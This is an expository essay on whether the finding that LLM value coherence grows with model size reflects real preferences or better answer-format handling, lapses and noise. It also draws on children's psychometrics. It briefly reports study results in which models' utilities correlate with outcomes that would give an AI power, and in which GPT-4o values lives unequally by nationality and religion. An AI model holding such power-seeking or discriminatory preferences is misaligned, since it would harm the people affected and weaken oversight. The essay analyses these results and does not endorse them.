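# Reporting values and having them: how to read the finding that value coherence grows with model size

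## Why a more consistent answer need not mean a stronger value

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers who want to know what such a model favours usually ask it, as pollsters ask people. In a value test, they ask the model a long series of questions about which of two things is better and look for a pattern in the answers.

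One such pattern is value coherence, meaning how well a respondent's choices fit together. Choosing tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea forms a cycle, which no single ranking of the drinks can explain. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that such cycles become rarer as language models become more capable, and concluded that value systems emerge with scale.

To answer coherently, a respondent needs more than coherent preferences. It also needs reporting competence, the ability to understand the question and express an answer in the required form. Reporting competence also tends to improve with model size, so a curve of coherence against size reflects both preferences and reporting competence, and the curve alone cannot show how much each contributes. Psychologists know this problem from testing young children. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities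 of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) points out that a child may fail a test only because they did not understand the question. Difficulties like this, which are unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, are called task demands.

### The question and the scale

In the test that Mazeika and colleagues built, each question describes two states of the world, A and B, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Some options are trivial (the model receives a kayak) and some are grave (global poverty falls by 10%). This is a forced choice, since the model must respond with only the letter and cannot say "neither" or "equal". Because models have response biases, such as picking A whatever it stands for, the researchers ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers, a step called order averaging. For most experiments, they give the model each prompt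 ten times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They treat the share of answers that go to an option as the probability that the model prefers it.

The wording, the letters, the repeats and the scoring make up the elicitation, the procedure for getting an answer. A weak model can make mistakes with any of them.

"Scale" can refer to several quantities. Hu and Frank measured it by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and in a separate analysis by how long a single model had trained. Mazeika and colleagues ranked their models by score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. A model needs some skill with lettered options to do well on MMLU, and the value test requires the same skill. Measured coherence would therefore rise somewhat with MMLU score even if the models differed only in how well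 they handle letters.

### Reporting a value and having one

Reporting a value means giving answers, in whatever format the test requires, that favour one thing over another. Having a value is harder to define. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values underlies much survey research, includes among the defining features of values that they apply across situations, are ranked by importance and guide action (restated in Schwartz, 2022). Philosophers have a similar idea about desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses Robert Stalnaker's version, in which desiring something means being disposed to do what would probably bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Some rival accounts also require a disposition to feel pleasure, and others an internal state with the right structure. A model's choices cannot settle whether it meets those further conditions,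 but they are evidence about whether it has the disposition Stalnaker describes.

Work on language models has mostly treated values as dispositions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure that its subjective judgments reflect across diverse contexts. "Latent" means that nobody observes the structure directly, so researchers use tests to try to measure it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which not every stable output policy is a value. On this view, a value-like disposition should influence perception, planning and action when surface details change, and should persist when no immediate approval is available.

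A working definition of "having" a value is having a stable disposition that shows in actions and in choices across question formats. A pattern that appears in one kind of question and disappears in another does not meet this definition. For example, Mazeika and colleagues had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the same countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale without a middle option, but it rated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral option. The ranking therefore depends on the format. This does not quite prove that it was an artefact, since a person with a slight and embarrassing preference would also choose a neutral answer when one is offered.

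GPT-4o is not a special case. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases. A forced choice would have recorded those answers as preferences. The researchers also tested whether models that score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, have stated value rankings that better match the rankings implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. The result depended on the answer format. When neutral answers were available only for the stated values, the match improved with capability (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When neutral answers were available throughout, or not at all, there was no detectable trend. Sixteen models is a small sample, and a trend found in only one of three formats is weak evidence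 for any claim about scale.

### Four reasons the curve could rise

Larger models might give more coherent answers because their preferences have more structure. They might also do so because they follow instructions better, comply better with the answer format, or have less noise in their answers, none of which is about values. All four explanations probably hold to some degree.

Instruction following improves greatly with model size. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to models of the Qwen3.5 family, then repeated them with the instruction to pick a wrong option. To rule out ignorance, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct answer 71% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, while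 the largest, with 27 billion, did so 0.5% to 4% of the time. The researchers read each choice directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters, so formatting cannot explain the difference. On one set of arithmetic problems, though, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than a model a third of its size. In a value test, a small model asked which of two states of the world it would prefer may similarly, in effect, answer some other question, such as which sounds more familiar.

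Models may also fail to answer in the requested format. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, a 2025 benchmark of medical coding, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied in 1.5% of its responses, while every model above four billion parameters complied in at least 93.9%. But compliance doesn't depend only on size. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that Qwen produced broken outputs in 65% of cases at 9 billion parameters and 42% at 122 billion, whereas Google's Gemma 4, at 31 billion, produced none.

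A valid letter that stands for the wrong option is harder to notice than a broken output. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, a paper from 2022, treated linking an answer to its letter as a separate skill and noted that larger models seemed to have more of it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, have since looked for this step inside two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states while the models answered multiple-choice questions. The classifiers could identify the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could identify its letter only later, close to the point of answering. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal still tracked the winning option and the late signal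 tracked its new letter. In these models, deciding and reporting are therefore separate steps, and a model could get the first right and the second wrong. The questions had factual answers, so it remains a guess that preferences work the same way. *Survey Response Generation*, a 2025 comparison of ways to draw survey answers from models, gives the guess some support, since it found that models of one to three billion parameters often contradicted themselves when the answer scale was reversed or relabelled.

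A larger model's answers may also be more consistent because sampling adds less noise to them. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same factual exam questions ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers agreed. At temperature 1.0, the setting that Mazeika and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 50% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 94%. At temperature 0.3 the figures were 79% and 98%, so a good part of the gap between the two models depends on a setting that the researcher picks. The models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. But the larger model's greater consistency on exam questions is not a reason to think it cares more about the answers.

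More structured preferences account for whatever the other three explanations do not, but data that fit any of the four are easy to read as evidence of such preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a 2026 study of what models would pay for an attribute, fitted a standard statistical model of choice to each language model's answers, but no fit was possible for the smaller ones. These may have had no stable preferences, or they may have had preferences that they could not express in the A/B format. The larger models were also biased towards one position, though less so.

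### A model of lapses

Simple arithmetic shows how much reporting competence alone can change the curve. People in perception experiments sometimes press the wrong button even when the right answer is plain, and researchers describe these errors with a lapse rate. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) defines it as the probability of an error that remains even when the stimulus is strong. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of human vision, warns that leaving lapses out of the analysis may badly distort the other estimates. For a value test, let the lapse rate L be the share of answers determined by something other than the content of the options.

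Take a model that prefers X to Y with a true probability of 0.95 and lapses on 60% of questions, always by picking A. When X stands under A, the model picks it with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 = 0.98. When X stands under B, the probability is only 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Order averaging gives 0.68. In general, with both orders averaged, a lapse counts as half a vote for each option:

observed probability = (1 − L) × true probability + L × 0.5

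Suppose the model also considers a third option, Z, and ranks X above Y above Z, with a true probability of 0.95 for each pair. We draw one answer per pair, independently. The answers can then form a circle, such as X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If q is the observed probability of the answer that fits the ranking, the two possible circles have probabilities q × q × (1 − q) and (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q, which add up to q × (1 − q). The table gives the result for two imaginary models with identical preferences, using illustrative numbers that don't come from an experiment.

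| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True probability for each pair | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lapse rate L | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Observed probability | 0.68 | 0.9275 |
| Triads that form a circle | 21.8% | 6.7% |

A respondent who tosses a coin every time goes round in circles 25% of the time, so the small model looks almost random. The large one is close to the 4.75% that a model with these preferences would show if it never lapsed. A plot of the two would show coherence rising steeply with size, and the preferences never changed. (In psychologists' terms the test lacks measurement invariance, since equal preferences yield unequal answers.)

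An observed probability of 0.68 is equally consistent with a strong preference and many lapses or a mild preference and no lapses, so the probability alone can't distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues address part of this problem. They noticed that GPT-4o picks A in both orders when the choice is between $3,000 and a car, yet it reliably picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret "always A" as the way a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. That seems right for this example, because the habit takes over where the two options are about equally good. Their broader evidence is less persuasive. A statistical model that gives each option a number and predicts choices from the differences fits many language models' answers much better after the answers are averaged over both orders. But averaging cancels a habit of picking one letter whatever its cause, so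 it would improve the fit just as much if a small model picked A because it had lost track of the question.

### Catch items

What the equation needs is a separate estimate of L. Catch items can supply one: questions in the same format whose answer is obvious to anyone who understands them, for instance which of two sums of money is larger. A respondent who never lapses gets them all right. One who does lapse gets half of the lapsed items right by luck, so the share of correct answers is 1 − L/2. The small model in the illustration would score 70%, which gives L = 0.60, and the large model 97.5%, which gives L = 0.05. Turning the equation round gives the correction:

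true probability = (observed probability − L/2) / (1 − L)

This gives (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.95 for the small model and (0.9275 − 0.025) / 0.95 = 0.95 for the large one, so the false trend disappears.

In practice, the correction is fragile when it is large. If the small model had scored 72% on the catch items, the corrected probability would be 0.91, but with a score of 68% it would be 1.00. With 100 catch items, the standard error on such a score is more than four percentage points, and reducing it to two takes around 500 items. In research on human perception, *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) calls estimates of lapse rates notoriously prone to bias.

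Adding items will not fix the other weakness, the questionable assumption that a model lapses as often on value questions as on catch items. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in questions with 20 possible answers and counted how often Qwen3-8B's answer changed. They estimated the model's certainty separately, by having it judge each option alone. Shuffling changed 7% of answers when the model was nearly certain and more than a third when it was unsure. Averaging over rotations of the list reduced the problem without removing it. This is less of a problem for a value test with two options, which has only two possible orders. But the link between doubt and position still matters, because catch items are designed to leave no doubt, and a model may therefore lapse less often on them than on value questions.

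Large models can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times at a low temperature. Both were highly consistent on mathematics, but when asked to guess which emoji belonged to a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions. Guessing emojis is hardly a moral task, but the result suggests that consistency on obvious questions is little evidence of consistency on subjective ones.

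If lapses are rarer on catch items than on value questions, the correction is too small, and it can be far too small. Suppose the small model lapses on 60% of value questions but only 20% of catch items, and the large model on 10% and 5%. The true probability is still 0.95 for both. The measured probabilities are 0.68 and 0.905 before correction, and 0.725 and about 0.926 after it, so about nine tenths of the false trend remains. Harder catch items would help, but a catch item needs a known right answer, and nobody has one for a hard question about values unless the researchers put the preference into the model themselves.

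## The 2025 study that found coherence rising with capability

The claim that values emerge as models get larger rests on several measurements in *Utility Engineering*, and lapses explain some of them much more easily than others. Mazeika and colleagues, a team led from the Center for AI Safety, released the study in February 2025 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted to know whether a model's answers to thousands of comparisons fit a single scale from worse to better.

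### From answers to utilities

The researchers started with 500 outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive $10", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" or "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". These make 124,750 pairs. Asking about all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers asked about 8,965, or 7%. Each model answered 20 times per pair, ten times in each order, for a total of almost 180,000 answers.

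An algorithm chooses the pairs in rounds. It starts by pairing each outcome with two others at random and fits a first set of utilities to the answers. It then selects up to 500 new pairs, favoring outcomes that seem nearly equal in utility and have come up least often, and fits the utilities again. Close pairs are useful because their answers are hard to predict. Once a model has put an asteroid strike near the bottom and $500,000 near the top, comparing the two directly adds little. But if a model answers erratically, the first fits are poor, and the algorithm may choose later pairs less well. The researchers tested the final utilities on random pairs not used in the fitting.

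To predict choices from differences in utility, Mazeika and colleagues chose a Thurstonian utility model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the respondent picks x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the fraction equals 0.5 and the figure drops to 69%.

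Only the ratio matters, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes none of the predictions. We therefore can't tell from the fitted utilities whether a respondent cares little about a difference or answers noisily. But lapses would put a ceiling on the choice probabilities. As two outcomes move further apart in utility, the Thurstonian probability climbs towards 100%, whereas a respondent with lapse rate L never chooses the preferred outcome with probability above 1 − L/2. Adding a lapse rate to the formula would be an easy way to look for that ceiling in the existing data.

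### The trends

The researchers report 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones in the study's text, but the appendix lists 28 open-weight models. They plotted each measure against MMLU score.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence (how lopsided the 20 answers to a pair are) | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle among three outcomes, on a log scale | −0.79 |
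| Share of held-out pairs that the fitted utilities predict correctly | 0.76 |
| Error in valuing gambles with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing uncertain events with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar scores | −0.98 |

According to the text, the probability of a cycle falls below 1% for the largest models. The NeurIPS version also reports a base-10 logarithm of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is a probability of about 2.5%.

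In that version, Mazeika and colleagues no longer call the models' internal utilities "genuine", but they add a sentence claiming to establish for the first time that language models have meaningful values in the decision-theoretic sense. They also add a baseline that simulates a respondent choosing A or B by coin toss. Its average confidence is 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 tosses seldom split evenly, and its utilities predict 50.3% of held-out pairs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o are 90.3% and 92.0%.

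The baseline shows that GPT-4o's coherence is not an artifact of the fitting method. The main worry, though, is that noise hides coherence in small models, and comparing GPT-4o with a coin doesn't test that. If anything, the baseline slightly supports this rival explanation. The plotted confidence scores start at roughly 60%, about the same as the coin's score, but the plotted prediction scores start at roughly 65%, well above the coin's. So the weakest models' answers seem to contain some order under a good deal of noise.

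### Confidence, cycles and fit

Lapses affect confidence more than any other measure. The small model in the earlier illustration has strong preferences, but with a lapse rate of 60%, its measured confidence would be about 68%.

It is also odd that the researchers use confidence to measure completeness. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the respondent either prefers one or is indifferent, so an indifferent respondent has complete preferences but a confidence near 50%. Forced choice also hides real gaps in preferences. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed models to give neutral answers, Gemma-3-4B picked "equal preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly picked "depends". "Depends" may mean that the model has no preference without more context. A forced choice between A and B, averaged over both orders, can turn both answers into the same even split.

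Random lapses affect the prediction score less, because it uses only the majority answer for each pair. The same small model gives its preferred option in an average of 13.6 out of 20 answers, and the majority answer is right in about 98% of pairs. Repeating the question therefore removes most of the effect of random lapses on strong preferences, which is a merit of the design. It helps less when preferences are mild. With a true probability of 0.7 and the same lapse rate, the majority is right in about 74% of pairs, compared with 95% for a model that never lapses. Most of the other pairs end in a tie. Repetition doesn't help if a model misreads a question in the same way every time.

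Lapses can therefore explain a low prediction score in a small model only if they are very frequent, the preferences are mild, or the errors are repeatable. All three are plausible at half a billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in the study, but this explanation needs stronger assumptions than the one for confidence. The explanation for cycles probably falls somewhere in between. The coin-tossing baseline has a cycle score of −0.484, or about 33%, more than the 25% that single independent coin tosses would give. The study's count must therefore differ from the simple one in the earlier illustration, perhaps in how it handles ties, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

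The horizontal axis is also a problem, because MMLU scores depend partly on skill at answering with letters. Plotting coherence against the number of parameters within one model family would avoid this. The study's Qwen2.5 models would suit such a plot well, since they run from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, small models would still have to answer the value questions with letters, so the new plot would remove the problem from only one axis.

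### Gambles

An agent has the expected utility property if it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The researchers elicited models' utilities for gambles and outcomes separately, then measured the average gap between each gamble's utility and the weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores.

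Noise widens the gap even for an agent that obeys the rule perfectly. Suppose each measured utility has an independent error with standard deviation s. For a fifty-fifty gamble, the variance of the gap is s² + s²/4 + s²/4 = 1.5s², so the average absolute gap is about 0.98s. The measured violation is then almost as large as the measurement error and shrinks with it.

Larger models are also better at arithmetic, but it is less clear whether that counts as a rival explanation. A model that can't work out what a gamble is worth may have no settled preference about it to report. If so, better arithmetic improves the preference itself. The gambles with unstated odds raise the same question. In one, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning it. A model needs to know who is likely to run before it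 can value these outcomes consistently.

### Why capable models look alike

The study also reports that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable, which the researchers call utility convergence. They suggest that overlapping training data causes it, but noise alone can produce this kind of convergence.

Psychologists have long known that measurement error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects true differences and not error. If the errors in two measures are independent,

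observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose that all models, large and small, have utilities that truly correlate at 0.9 with one another, but that reliability is 0.3 for the small models and 0.95 for the large ones. The measured correlation will be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 between two small models, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 between two large ones, and 0.48 between a small model and a large one. A chart of these correlations, sorted by capability, would brighten towards one corner even though the models' values had not converged. The researchers' chart of 21 models looks much like this. It shows cosine similarity, which is the same as correlation when each model's utilities average zero.

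Independent noise can only lower a correlation, so the agreement among the large models is real. Whether the small models share it remains open. Measuring each model twice would give an estimate of its reliability, and dividing the correlation by that estimate would correct for the noise. With a reliability of 0.3, a correlation of 0.27 would become 0.9. Like the correction for lapses, this one is sensitive to small errors in the estimate. A reliability estimate of 0.25 would give a corrected correlation of 1.08, which is impossible.

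The figure of −0.98 for spread, apparently the strongest result in the table, is strong partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They grouped each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities varied within the group. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the curve.

Models may also converge in what they believe. The outcomes describe news about the world, and how much a model values news depends on what it already believes. In a limitations section new to the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured and so assigns little utility to news of a cure. They report finding little such distortion in practice. Still, more capable models know more of the same facts, which could make their utilities more similar without any change in what they value.

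One result suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the difference between small and large models. The researchers rated how much non-coercive power each outcome would give an AI and correlated these ratings with each model's utilities. If small models had the same preferences as large ones but with more noise, this correlation should be weaker in small models. Instead it was moderate across models and hardly changed with MMLU score (a correlation of 0.12). This is a single comparison, and small models may still be noisier if their preferences also differ in a way that happens to offset the noise.

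### Robustness checks on two capable models

The researchers repeated the test with superficial changes to see whether the utilities depended on the wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitals and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the questions inside long records of software work. The new utilities correlated strongly with the originals, far more strongly than random numbers did.

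These checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Despite its name, GPT-4o-mini is one of the more capable models in the study, ranking sixteenth from the bottom by MMLU score in the chart of 21 models, just above the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The checks therefore don't cover small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, which matter for the rival explanation. If the small models' utilities changed whenever the labels did, their low coherence would be due at least partly to the labels. Running the label check on the whole range of models would be the most useful addition to the study, and would require no new questions.

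The checks also make only small changes. *Randomness, Not Representation* made larger ones in a different test, a set of opinion questions with rating scales. It reversed the order of the scale and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. In five large models, including GPT-4o, the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' human responses. This doesn't refute the 2025 finding, since rating scales and paired outcomes may well differ in sensitivity, but it does mean that a large model can pass a check on labels and still depend on the format.

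### Evidence beyond the letters

Mazeika and colleagues have three results that don't come from lettered answers alone, and these are the best evidence in the study.

One piece of evidence comes from linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. The researchers fed a model the text of one outcome at a time and trained a probe to predict its utility. The probe's predictions of the model's choices were close to chance in small models, but nearly as accurate as those of the fitted utilities in large ones. The probe reads the activations before the model has to choose between outcomes, so something in a large model tracks the utilities apart from the step of picking a letter.

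The growth of this effect is harder to interpret, because the probes are trained on each model's own A/B answers. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, its probe is trained and tested on that noise, and could fail even if the model's activations ranked the outcomes perfectly. In an online discussion of the study, one commenter added that larger models offer more activations to choose from, so probes for any property might improve with size. A useful control would be to train the small model's probe on a large model's utilities. If that probe succeeded, it would show that the small model contains the information but fails to report it. That information could still be about which outcomes are widely considered good, rather than which ones the model prefers.

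In another experiment, the researchers asked open-ended questions, for instance which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They then checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility in the A/B test. The share of matches rose with MMLU score (a correlation of 0.87) and passed 60% in the largest models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 36.6%. (The researchers measured this last figure for comparison with a fine-tuned version of the same model.)

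A match of 60% between two quite different formats is evidence that the large models' preferences are stable, and it meets part of the working definition of having a value. It is weaker evidence that this stability grows with model size. A small model that always names the painting it truly prefers will still score only 35% if its noisy A/B answers identify that painting 35% of the time. A small model may also know little about the museum's collection, in which case the question tests its knowledge of art.

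The remaining experiment concerns instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, if Bob works hard for a promotion, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out. If he doesn't work for it, the chances are 20% and 80%. If the promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The researchers looked for the ending values that best explained each model's utilities and measured the remaining error. This error tended to be lower in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.56).

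They then replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The errors were much higher and no longer fell with capability (a correlation of 0.13). Reporting competence can't easily explain this difference. If a model reported arbitrary preferences with perfect accuracy, we would not expect them to fit the realistic version better. At least in the capable models, the utilities have a structure that matches how the world works.

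However, that structure may only reflect how people talk. People speak well of both hard work and promotions, and a model that had absorbed both attitudes would fit the realistic scenarios without valuing either for the sake of the other. The experiment also can't show that small models lack the structure, since noise in their answers would raise the error in both versions. So it rules out one explanation of the large models' coherence, but how to interpret the rise in coherence with model size remains as uncertain as before.

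### "Always pick A"

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference when it gives the same letter whichever order the two options come in. How to interpret the small models' results depends largely on whether they are right. In pairs where a model's confidence was below 70%, they found that GPT-4o tended to pick A whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A model that has no preference but must answer might well settle on one letter.

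The example of $3,000 and a car is good evidence for GPT-4o because it includes a control. By changing the amount, the researchers showed that GPT-4o could follow the question and that the habit appeared only where the options were close. They give no such example for a small model, and the better fit after order averaging can't settle the matter, since it would also appear if the model had lost track of the letters. (Letter bias in survey answers has misled researchers about scale before.)

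If "always A" expresses indifference, it should disappear when one option is obviously better, whereas a failure to handle the format should persist. The 500 outcomes already include options suited to this test, such as receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. A small model that still picks A in both orders for that pair is unlikely to be indifferent between the two sums. Counting such answers for each model would give an estimate of its lapse rate, which the scaling curves lack.

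In the online discussion, a reader who had run the released code noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika replied that the sums often came out in the right order when the researchers asked about every possible pair. That seems enough to explain the errors in the stronger models, since 7% of the pairs can't establish the order of all neighbouring sums. A test of lapses should therefore use direct answers about money, not the order of the fitted utilities.

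### Which question is the model answering?

The same discussion included an objection to forced choice itself. A person might reject the premise of a question, or prefer to do nothing, and pick an option only because the instructions require one. Their answer could then have almost no connection with what they would do if the choice were real. Mazeika replied that behavioural economists use forced choice all the time and that the utility model records such answers as indifference. That is true if people who reject the question choose at random or always pick the same letter. But if they choose by some other feature of the options, such as which one sounds more pleasant, their answers would be consistent and the model would fit them well.

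The reader who had run the code found a case where the wording seemed to matter in this way. GPT-4o-mini had sometimes chosen $30 for itself over a stranger being saved from a terminal illness. Mazeika couldn't reproduce the choice, and the reader's later attempts gave varying results. But the model's explanation suggested it had compared two pieces of good news and had not assumed that taking the money meant the stranger would die.

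The reader therefore rewrote the questions so that each option also stated what would happen to the people in the other one, and recalculated the study's exchange rates between lives. With the original wording, GPT-4o's exchange rate was 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist's life. With the new wording, it fell to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

The way the researchers calculate exchange rates helps explain such large changes. They assume that the utility of saving N people from a group is a × ln(N) + b and find the numbers at which two groups have equal utility. If a is the same for both groups, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a, so a moderate preference can produce a strikingly large ratio. The rewording lowered the rate from 5.9 to 1.4. The natural logarithms of those rates are 1.77 and 0.34, so the rewording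 removed about four fifths of the underlying difference in utility.

Mazeika replied that the original questions were meant to compare the states of the world that a piece of news implies, so a version that spells out the deaths describes different states and should give different utilities. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. But this defence makes it hard to read the original ratios as the worth of a life, which is how the study presents them in its claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

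GPT-4o's answers stayed coherent after the rewording. The study's own checks on phrasing could not have revealed the problem, because they only changed how the preference was asked for, with wordings such as "Which option do you prefer?", and left open what would happen to the people in the option not chosen. A capable model can resolve an ambiguity like this the same way thousands of times, so its answers will have few cycles and fit a utility model well even if the researchers meant a different question. Other researchers have since retested the preferences with graded options, where it is clear in advance which option is better.

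## Children's self-reports and choices: what changes with age

Ten-year-olds describe their personalities less coherently than twenty-year-olds do. Their personalities may be less organised, or the children may just be worse at filling in questionnaires. Psychologists have worked for decades on distinguishing these explanations, with far larger samples than anyone has of language models. Their standard tool is a test for measurement invariance.

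### Equal traits, equal answers

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same trait give the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to:

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

Because the trait is latent, researchers can't check this directly. Instead they assume that each answer has a simple form:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone at the trait's zero point, which is usually set at one group's average. The loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait. The error is everything else that affects the answer, including lapses. Researchers test whether these three are equal across groups in stages, adding a requirement at each stage.

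| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much a trait varies and what it goes along with |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The error variances as well | How strongly the raw answers correlate |

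If only a few items fail, researchers often let those items differ between groups and base the comparison on the rest. They call this partial invariance.

Suppose that 10-year-olds and 20-year-olds are equally outgoing, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. They rate themselves from 1 to 7 on three items, each with a loading of 0.9. Both groups have an intercept of 5 for "is talkative" and "makes friends easily". For "enjoys parties", the intercept is 5 for the 20-year-olds but 3.5 for the 10-year-olds, who go to fewer parties. The average score is then 5 for the older group and 4.5 for the younger one. Someone who attributed this gap to outgoingness would wrongly estimate a sizeable difference of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 standard deviations.

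The mistake is visible in the individual items. One answer falls by 1.5 points and the other two do not change, whereas a true difference of 0.56 would lower all three by half a point. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis tests for this kind of unevenness. The researcher specifies which items belong to which trait and fits the equation to all groups at once, at first letting loadings and intercepts differ between groups. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts. If a step makes the fit clearly worse, invariance fails at that level.

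An invariance test can't detect a bias that shifts every item equally. If 10-year-olds rated themselves half a point lower on every item out of modesty, the data would look the same as if they were less outgoing. A failed test is also hard to interpret. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that the results don't show why invariance fails.

### One questionnaire from 11 to 84

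Brandt, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Personality across the lifespan*, ran these tests on a short German questionnaire about the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality research uses: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had answers to the same 16 items from 1,090 sixth graders and 18,789 adults aged up to 84.

The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, equals 1 for a perfect fit, and by convention a drop of 0.010 or more when constraints are added counts as a failure. The index was 0.981 with the same five traits in every age group and 0.975 with equal loadings, so metric invariance held. It fell to 0.939 with equal intercepts, so full scalar invariance did not hold. The researchers then freed 5 of the 16 items' intercepts, one at a time, each time choosing the one that caused the most misfit, until the drop was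 0.009. Because they stopped as soon as the fit passed, the count of 11 items with equal intercepts depends somewhat on the cut-off.

One of the five, "is curious", had an intercept of 4.76 for the children and 5.49 for everyone else, on a seven-point scale. A child who is just as open to experience as an adult would therefore give an answer 0.73 points lower. Openness has four items, so this one would pull the child's average down by about 0.18 points. Children had their own intercepts on two items, fewer than adults aged 17 to 30, who had them on three.

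On this evidence, 11-year-olds use the questionnaire much as adults do. But Brandt and colleagues did not test for strict invariance, because they saw no reason to assume that unsystematic errors are equally large at every age. Omitting that test is reasonable for comparing averages, but it is the most important test for comparing coherence, because larger errors alone would lower coherence.

### Agreeing with everything

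Soto, John and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports*, studied coherence itself. They used data from 230,047 people aged 10 to 20 in the United States and Canada who had taken a personality test on a website in return for feedback. This total excludes the 2.5% who left several questions blank or repeatedly gave the same answer. The smallest age group was the 10-year-olds, with 1,754 participants. Each participant rated 44 short descriptions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

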